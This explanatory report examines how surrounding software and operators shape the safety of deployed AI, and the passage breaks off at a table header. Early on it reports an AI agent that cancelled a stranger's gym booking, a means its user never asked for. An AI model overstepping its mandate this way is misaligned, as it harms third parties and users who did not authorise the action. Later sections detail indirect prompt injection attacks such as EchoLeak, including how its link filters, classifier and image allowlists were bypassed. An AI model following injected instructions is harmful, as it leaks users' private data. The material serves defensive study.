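# How Surrounding Software and Human Operators Shape the Safety and Security of Deployed AI

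## What it means to treat an AI model as one part of a working system

An AI model is a program trained on data to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a patient's records into a risk score, or a question into a few paragraphs of text. Before a model can help or hurt anybody, other software has to feed it the input, and a program, machine or person has to act on the output. A deployed AI system consists of the model and the data, software, hardware, people and procedures involved in using it. Engineers who study accidents have argued for decades that safety is a property of such systems as a whole, and some AI researchers now make the same argument.

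How far the system extends is partly a matter of choice. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, define it very broadly, including data pipelines, user interfaces, review procedures, procurement and staff incentives. A definition that broad risks including everything. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the boundary as relative, so a model with its controlling software can be the whole system in one analysis and a single component in another, once somebody builds it into a larger product. That seems workable, provided the analyst states where the boundary is.

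### The parts and the loop

An interface is any point where the model exchanges data, commands or judgements with other software, hardware or people. The operator is the person who uses the system, supervises it or can override it while it runs. Some systems only give advice, such as a decision-support system that recommends a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. Others, such as AI agents, carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as to send an email or run a search, and ordinary software called the harness executes it. The harness also assembles the material that the model reads and enforces any limits on the agent's access to files, accounts and network connections. Lu and Bengio treat the part that plans and proposes actions as separate and call it the scaffold, but in looser usage "harness" covers both.

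A 2026 gym booking, which Lu and Bengio retell from ABC News, shows how the parts of a system act together. A man in Australia was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked his personal agent, which ran on OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude model, whether it could move him up. The agent read data from the gym's booking server and found that the server did not check who was asking to cancel a reservation. The model output a request to cancel the place of the first person on the list, the harness sent the request, and the server carried it out. The user, now third, told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not.

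Every deployed system runs some version of a loop in which data comes in, the model produces an output, the system acts on it, the operator sees the result, and correction follows. The loop runs many times a second in a car and perhaps once a month in a benefits office. In the gym case, it broke at more than one point. The model picked a means that the user had not asked for, and the server accepted a cancellation without checking whose reservation it was. Fixing either fault would have saved the stranger's place. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, write that when a model has tools, its mistakes change data, alter permissions or start processes that nobody can reverse, instead of appearing as wrong text that a reader might catch.

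A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Kroll and colleagues distinguish it from a loss, which is the harm itself, because engineers can look for hazards and remove them before any loss occurs. The gym's server was a hazard before any agent touched it because it did not check who owned a booking. It also shows why safety, which concerns unintended harm, is hard to separate from security, which concerns harm that an adversary intends. The same missing check exposed members' bookings to a meddling agent and to a malicious stranger, and adding it would have stopped both.

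### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

A reliable component consistently does what its specification requires. Engineers verify that the component meets the specification and validate that the specification describes the right thing. Kroll and colleagues point out that both checks depend on someone having anticipated the conditions, and that neither generally captures how the component will behave in combination with the rest of the system. They put AI benchmarks in the same category as these checks. A good score for accuracy, fairness or robustness is necessary, but it describes the model and does not establish that the system around it is safe.

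Two of their cases illustrate this. In the first, developers built an American health-care model to select high-risk patients for care, and used past spending as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Such a model could forecast spending perfectly and still cause this harm, because the harm comes from using forecast spending as a measure of illness. In the second, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem new to its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already been proven on a military tanker. The airliner version differed in ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

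Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a theory of accidents on this kind of evidence. In passages of her book quoted in *System safety* (2018), she treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability. A safe system enforces limits on the behaviour of all its parts, including people, and an accident means that this enforcement was missing or too weak. A broken part is only one way enforcement can fail, and the trade magazine Control printed her remark that, more and more often, "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer adequate. Her own method of hazard analysis, STPA, starts from control instead.

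In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow took a gloomier view, arguing that accidents are a normal product of tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but rejects his fatalism, because engineers choose tight coupling for its functionality and efficiency, and a simpler, looser design can usually meet the same basic goals. Engineers can inform the decision about how much risk to accept for the extra performance, but they cannot settle it, because it is a moral and political question.

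The quality of the model is still important. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that the most prominent route to harm was AI failure, meaning errors, malfunctions, or biased output. Hoffmann grouped failures of human oversight separately, along with a third category called integration harm, where a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. Because the database depends on journalists, it probably undercounts the less spectacular integration cases, so the ranking is weak evidence about the true proportions.

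### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

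Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It labelled each object, predicted where it would go and planned the car's path around it. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. A shortened version of the car's log follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
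| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
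| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Her path could have been predicted even with the wrong labels, because the successive positions of somebody walking steadily across a road point into the next lane. But each time the label changed, the part of Uber's software that predicted paths discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted either that she would stay still or that she would move as objects with that label typically do, which for a bicycle meant riding along its lane. The programmers had also not provided for pedestrians who set out to cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's training course used motorised dummies to drill operators on jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely.

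The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but did not brake for the next second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no sound alerted the operator that it had begun. Uber had also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, well below what the car could manage on that road, and limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach their cap, which is longer than the time that remained. If capped braking could not prevent a collision, the design ruled out braking hard to reduce the impact. The software sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

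The Volvo had a factory-installed emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. It was designed to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system switched on, using 20 variants of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

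That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency.

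Uber's oversight of its operators is hard to excuse. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, then it cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched hers. Uber must have known about the problem, because it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

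Of these failures, only the shifting labels clearly belong to the model. The others arose between parts of the system. The tracking history was lost between labelling and prediction, and the one-second wait came between planning and braking. The factory brake was off because it conflicted with Uber's equipment, and Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict by disabling it. Between car and operator, the failure was that the car gave no alert during the wait, and between operator and employer, it was that Uber didn't watch the video of the operator. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. Tempe is not a pure case of an accident without failed parts, because the labels were wrong and the operator broke a rule. Still, the NTSB regarded wrong labels as something any developer of such a car must expect and guard against with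 further layers of protection, and Uber had been removing those layers.

Uber's repairs support the same conclusion, because none of them needs a model that never errs. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, removed the delay, and put the second person back in the car. But when Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the newer software also labeled the woman correctly, and it braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from better connections between the parts.

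The crash no longer represents how driverless cars perform. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and counted 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police.

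### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Unlike Waymo's driverless cars, many AI systems keep a person in charge. One way this arrangement fails is automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Hoffmann suspects it affected the handling of an English test for immigrants to Britain, where the testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have discredited it. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their list.

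Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects automated advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. Experimenters have produced both errors, and Hoffmann warns that measures against such biases can make them worse.

Automation complacency affects how people monitor a machine, rather than how they take its advice. Hoffmann distinguishes a person in the loop, who takes an active part in each decision, from a person on the loop, who watches a machine act by itself and is supposed to step in when it goes wrong. Complacency is the decline in that supervision as attention drifts. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so improving a system's model can weaken the human supervision of it. The operator in Tempe had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

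## Errors that arise between an AI model and the software and data around it

Deployed AI systems also fail when nobody attacks them and the operator does nothing wrong. Usually one part of the system supplies something slightly different from what the next part assumes. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes many of these mismatches, drawing on work at Google. It estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data into and out of the model. Compilers can trace dependencies between programs, but far fewer tools at the time could trace dependencies on data, so long chains of them could build up unnoticed.

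### Stale, mislabelled and mismatched data

Sculley and colleagues give an example of an input that engineers could have removed safely had they known the model was using it. A shop changes its product numbers and feeds both the old and the new ones to its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model gets worse because it still relied on them for some products. Sculley and colleagues also mention inputs that the logging software recorded wrongly for a few days, which remain in the training data and look like any others.

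Correcting bad data can cause errors. If an input was miscalibrated during training, the model probably learned to compensate. When the team that owns the input fixes it, the compensation becomes an error, and the model's owners may not know that anything changed. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the model on a frozen copy of the input until they have checked the new version, but the frozen copy becomes outdated.

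Errors can also arise when live inputs differ from training inputs. An input that is available in the training data may be missing in live use, so engineers substitute something similar. The accuracy they measured in development was for the original input and may not hold for the substitute.

Language models can turn bad input into fluent text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym booking. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the page into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. Wu blames the surrounding software in all four incidents of this type, since the model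 only continued the text it received. This understates the model's role a little, because a better model might have recognised an error page.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the world, or in the data that describes it, after developers have built a system. Customers change their habits, spammers change their wording, and industrial equipment ages. Sculley and colleagues describe a less obvious form, in which engineers set a cut-off by hand, such as the score above which a filter treats an email as spam. When they later retrain the model on new data, its scores shift but the cut-off stays the same.

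One system can also cause drift in another. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, an improvement to the first changes what people click on, which changes the data the second learns from.

Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often that label occurs. This catches many sudden changes, but a useless model that always predicts the average would pass. Accuracy alone can also miss large changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of a system's outputs fell 6.5-fold. No standard metric in that study detected more than two of the seven kinds of failure examined.

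### Changed formats and unknown users

A bare number does not record what it measures, so a program that receives 40 cannot determine whether it means degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sculley and colleagues criticize machine-learning systems for passing around probabilities, weights and thresholds as bare numbers. The format of a language model's output is also unreliable. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists renamed fields, wrong data types and cut-off answers that the receiving program treats as complete. The parser in Wu's assistant found each item by counting lines, so it broke whenever the model left one out. Developers can require a fixed output format and reject anything that departs from it, but this does not catch false answers in the correct format.

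A model can also cause errors in programs that use its output. If a model writes its predictions to a shared file, other teams may start using them in their own programs without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these programs undeclared consumers. Any change to the model, even an improvement, can then break software that the model's engineers have never heard of. Access controls help because they force other teams to ask before using the predictions.

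Cloudflare (2025) describes in unusual detail how far the effects of a hidden assumption can spread. The company carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see some tables they already had access to. The query did not specify a database, so it began returning duplicates. The file grew past a limit of 200 features, although the model normally used about 60.

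Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, whether or not it came from a bot. Customers' rules for blocking bots based on that score worked as written, so they would have turned away many real visitors.

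Engineers were updating the database in stages, so good and bad files alternated, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack. They took about three hours to put back an old file and restore most traffic. The company has since said it will check the files it generates as strictly as user input.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

A model can receive the right data and still give the wrong answer because of faults in the software that runs its calculations. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 faults from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, that made answers worse without producing an error message. Of the 70 that developers had resolved, about 44% made answers less accurate while the text still looked normal, and about 19% came from rounding alone, with no mistake in the program's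 logic. One fault cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. When asked for the total of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 under a reference program and $100 under the faulty one.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found a similar pattern in problems that users reported with open-source models. Faults in text processing accounted for 41 of 239 reports of wrong behaviour but only 10 of 431 crashes. They include faults in the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. These faults are therefore harder to notice than a missing library, which stops the program.

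Gu and colleagues look for such faults by comparing the intermediate results of the suspect software with those of a trusted version. Since some rounding is normal, they calculate a ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the suspect program's result at low precision, X_R is the trusted program's result at low precision, and Y_R is the trusted program's result at full precision. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 suggests ordinary rounding error, and the first component after which the ratio stays high is the likely source of the fault. The method identified the right component on its first attempt in 80% of test cases, but it requires a correct version of the program to compare against.

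Large AI companies also run into these errors. In August 2025 users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced this to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another affected the step that picks the next word. Calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision could give different results for which word was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable word. Anthropic had patched that problem in December 2024. When engineers removed the patch in August, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a compiler bug that the patch had been hiding.

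Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

In spring 2026, faults in the harness made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two other changes also reduced quality, one of them an instruction to keep answers short. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, did not change.

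### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

A mismatch between two levels of precision also caused a Patriot air defence battery to fail during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. Although the Patriot was not an AI model in the modern sense, it automatically predicted where a target would be. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US congressional audit office GAO, explains what went wrong.

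After the radar picked up a possible Scud, the software calculated where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. The calculation needed the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011001100…). According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer kept only 23 of them after the point, which made its value for 0.1 too small by one part in about a million, or 2⁻²⁰. The arithmetic for 100 hours of running is short:

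- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's table shows how the range gate moved as the error grew.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

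The last figure assumes a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because the system lost track of a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours.

Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the error, leaving about a microsecond over a one-second gap. But programmers had modified the 20-year-old software to handle fast missiles, and had added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full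 0.34-second error in the answer and made the system worse than it was before the change.

The Army knew about the fault before the attack. Its engineers had designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf, crews left batteries in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the attack came. On 11 February, Israel reported a 20% shift after eight hours. The office in charge of the Patriot assumed that other users did not run theirs that long, and never worked out when the system would stop tracking. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. Rebooting, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day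 after the attack.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, blames the failure on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. That fits the facts, but its claim that better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure seems too strong. The Army had the Israeli data, and a warning to reboot every eight hours would have been enough to keep the range gate usable. The Patriot might still have failed to destroy this Scud, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether it could hit Scuds at all.

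### Language models that defer to a code-checking tool

The Patriot office underestimated a warning, but language models that receive reports from other software seem more likely to accept false reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, using models that audit computer code for security flaws. Many companies give such models the output of a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Like a person using an automated aid, the model may then show automation bias toward another piece of software.

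Liu and Gao paired functions containing real vulnerabilities with their repaired versions. They built their own analysis tool and attached different notes to the same code. Some audits had no notes. Others had all the true notes, only those relevant to the repair, or only those irrelevant to it. Some vulnerable functions came with a false assurance that the missing safety check was present, and some repaired functions came with a false warning that the check was absent. A careful reader of the function could refute every false note. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

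True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances made models miss more vulnerabilities. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations, and two other models fell by 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. On repaired functions, they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the line in question and found the check. It disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances.

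Accuracy is an awkward measure here, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move in either direction. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note pushed verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

They calculated the first bracket on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If models followed both kinds equally, A would be zero. On seven models they had not used before, A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six.

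Inability to refute the claims explains only part of this. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model seems to look for a way to check an alarm but to move on after an assurance without checking it.

The remedies were mixed:

- **Rewording the notes.** Presenting assurances as claims still to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% at first. On new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was not significant.
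- **Showing the evidence.** Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help.
- **Removing assurances.** This gave no protection against false ones, since the model still missed the flaws, and it cost 10 points on vulnerable functions when the notes were true.
- **Checking in a separate step.** One call to the model checked every claim against the code, and the audit then received a list of the claims that had failed. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss under true notes. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be chance.

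The separate step is the most convincing of these, although it doubles the number of calls and has clearly worked for only one model. All the models were Chinese, and nine of the 11 configurations ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it is unknown how large the effect is in the strongest current systems. The researchers also invented the false notes, and a real tool makes different mistakes. Still, a company that feeds such a tool's guarantees to a model should probably check the guarantees before the alarms.

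### Why a failure rate does not describe these faults

Engineers often rate a hardware part by its mean time between failures. This works because parts wear out or break more or less at random, so a large sample gives a usable average. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software failures are systematic instead. A design fault causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and it remains until somebody changes the design or how people use the system.

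Whether the Patriot's clock fault caused a failure depended on how long the battery had been running. A crew that rebooted every eight hours would never have lost a Scud to the fault, but after two days of continuous running it would have lost every one. Tests lasting a few hours would have recorded no failures, however often the Army repeated them. A spare battery that had been running just as long would not have helped, because its radar would also have looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Similarly, the share of requests affected by Anthropic's routing bug rose from 0.8% to 16% because the traffic around the bug changed, while the bug itself stayed the same.

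Some of these faults look random from outside. Anthropic's compiler bug could spoil the answer to one request but not the next identical one, depending on how the servers grouped their work. A measured fault rate is still useful while the system and its use stay the same, which is why Waymo's crash figures are informative. Applying that rate to a new city, a new software version or a longer shift requires fresh evidence.

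Past repairs are also a weak guide to what caused an incident. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) found that operational action or automatic recovery resolved most of the serious incidents in one large language-model service, without a change to the code. Such measures can end an incident without removing its cause. Rebooting a Patriot missile system similarly cleared its timing error but left the software fault in place.

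Wu's assistant had 4,286 automated tests, but people reading its output caught about 70% of the silent failures. Some failures had lasted 60 days, and the longest-lasting were between components, where no test ran. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the assistant's automated rules had prevented none of them, though rules written afterwards would stop 87% from recurring. It was almost inevitable that Wu would find no prevented incidents, since the review only covered failures that had happened. All of this evidence also comes from one system, whose operator classified the incidents. But 67 of the checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting no problems.

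## Attacks that reach an AI system through the content it reads

Wu's assistant turned an error page into industry news because the model worked with whatever text the surrounding software gave it. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing its task, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't require the attacker to use the system directly.

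### One stream of text and a borrowed authority

A language model receives its input as a single stream of text. The harness puts the developer's standing instructions into that stream, then the user's request, then any documents the task calls for. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them more weight, but commands still arrive in the same stream as everything else. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can guard against SQL injection by checking that each entry has the expected structure, but they can't check an email this way because ordinary language has no fixed structure.

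Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's emails, and one of them, from a stranger, contains text telling the assistant to forward a contract. The harness adds that email to the model's input along with the others. If the model treats the text as part of its task, it writes a request to forward the contract, and the harness sends that request from the user's account. The mail server accepts the request because it comes from an authorised user, so the stranger doesn't need a password.

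Computer security has an older name for a program in this position, the confused deputy. Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse it on their behalf. An ordinary program can avoid this by checking the permissions of whoever made each request. That is harder for a language model because its input doesn't reliably show who made each request.

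How much harm an attack can do depends on what the AI system can access. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A model exposed to untrusted content but lacking the other two can give its user a bad answer, but it can't leak private data. Connecting the same model to a mailbox and the internet creates the risk of theft without any change to the model. The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage even if it has no way to send data out.

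### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's input. Although only employees can use Copilot, an outsider can get text into that input by emailing one of them. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one email from outside could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

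For the attack to work, Copilot first had to retrieve the email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the group wrote a long email covering many workplace topics, so that Copilot would probably retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked. The hidden instructions then told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address and include that address in its answer. Whoever ran the server at that address could read the information in its logs. Several safeguards should have stopped the attack.

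| Safeguard | Why it failed |
| --- | --- |
| A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions | The email read like business instructions to a human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The user would have to click on the link | The link pointed to an image, which browsers load automatically |
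| The browser loaded images only from approved addresses | One approved address was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request |

Only the first row and the model's following of the email's instructions are specific to AI. The rest involves ordinary web software working roughly as its programmers intended. Browsers load images, and Teams fetches outside pages to preview them. Ravia compares the attack to a low-privilege program using a privileged one to read protected files, and argues that an outside email should never have been able to direct the model towards internal data.

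Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave a score of 7.5, mainly because it did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component. The same record lists no exploitation, so EchoLeak was a serious hazard but, as far as anyone knows, caused no loss.

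Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of something researchers had already found in a dozen products. That seems more accurate than Ravia's description of it as the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Copilot in February 2024, which also used an email to make Copilot gather private data and put it in a link. The user still had to click that link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step.

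Similar flaws have kept appearing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw through which injected commands could expose information (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

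### How often the attacks succeed

These cases show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. The largest body of evidence on its success rate comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with help from AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

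The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a product review or a comment in code. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

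Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Agents that call tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). General ability did not reliably predict resistance to attack, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored nearly the same on a test of hard science questions despite their different attack success rates. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw the models only under random names.

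Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off the extra filters normally used with some of the models.

In other respects the rates are too low. They leave out attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. A rate per attempt also understates the danger from somebody persistent. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would need 139 of them for an even chance of at least one success:

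1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so repeated attempts would have worked in some scenarios and perhaps never in others.

Successful attacks often worked on other models too. When the organisers reran the 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who develops an attack on one product therefore has a fair chance of using it on another.

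Newer models have done much better on at least one test. In July 2026 the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, counting an attack as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic commissioned the test. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the results, along with a separate test in which people approved most dangerous commands, to support replacing most requests for human approval with an automated check.

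| Product and permission mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
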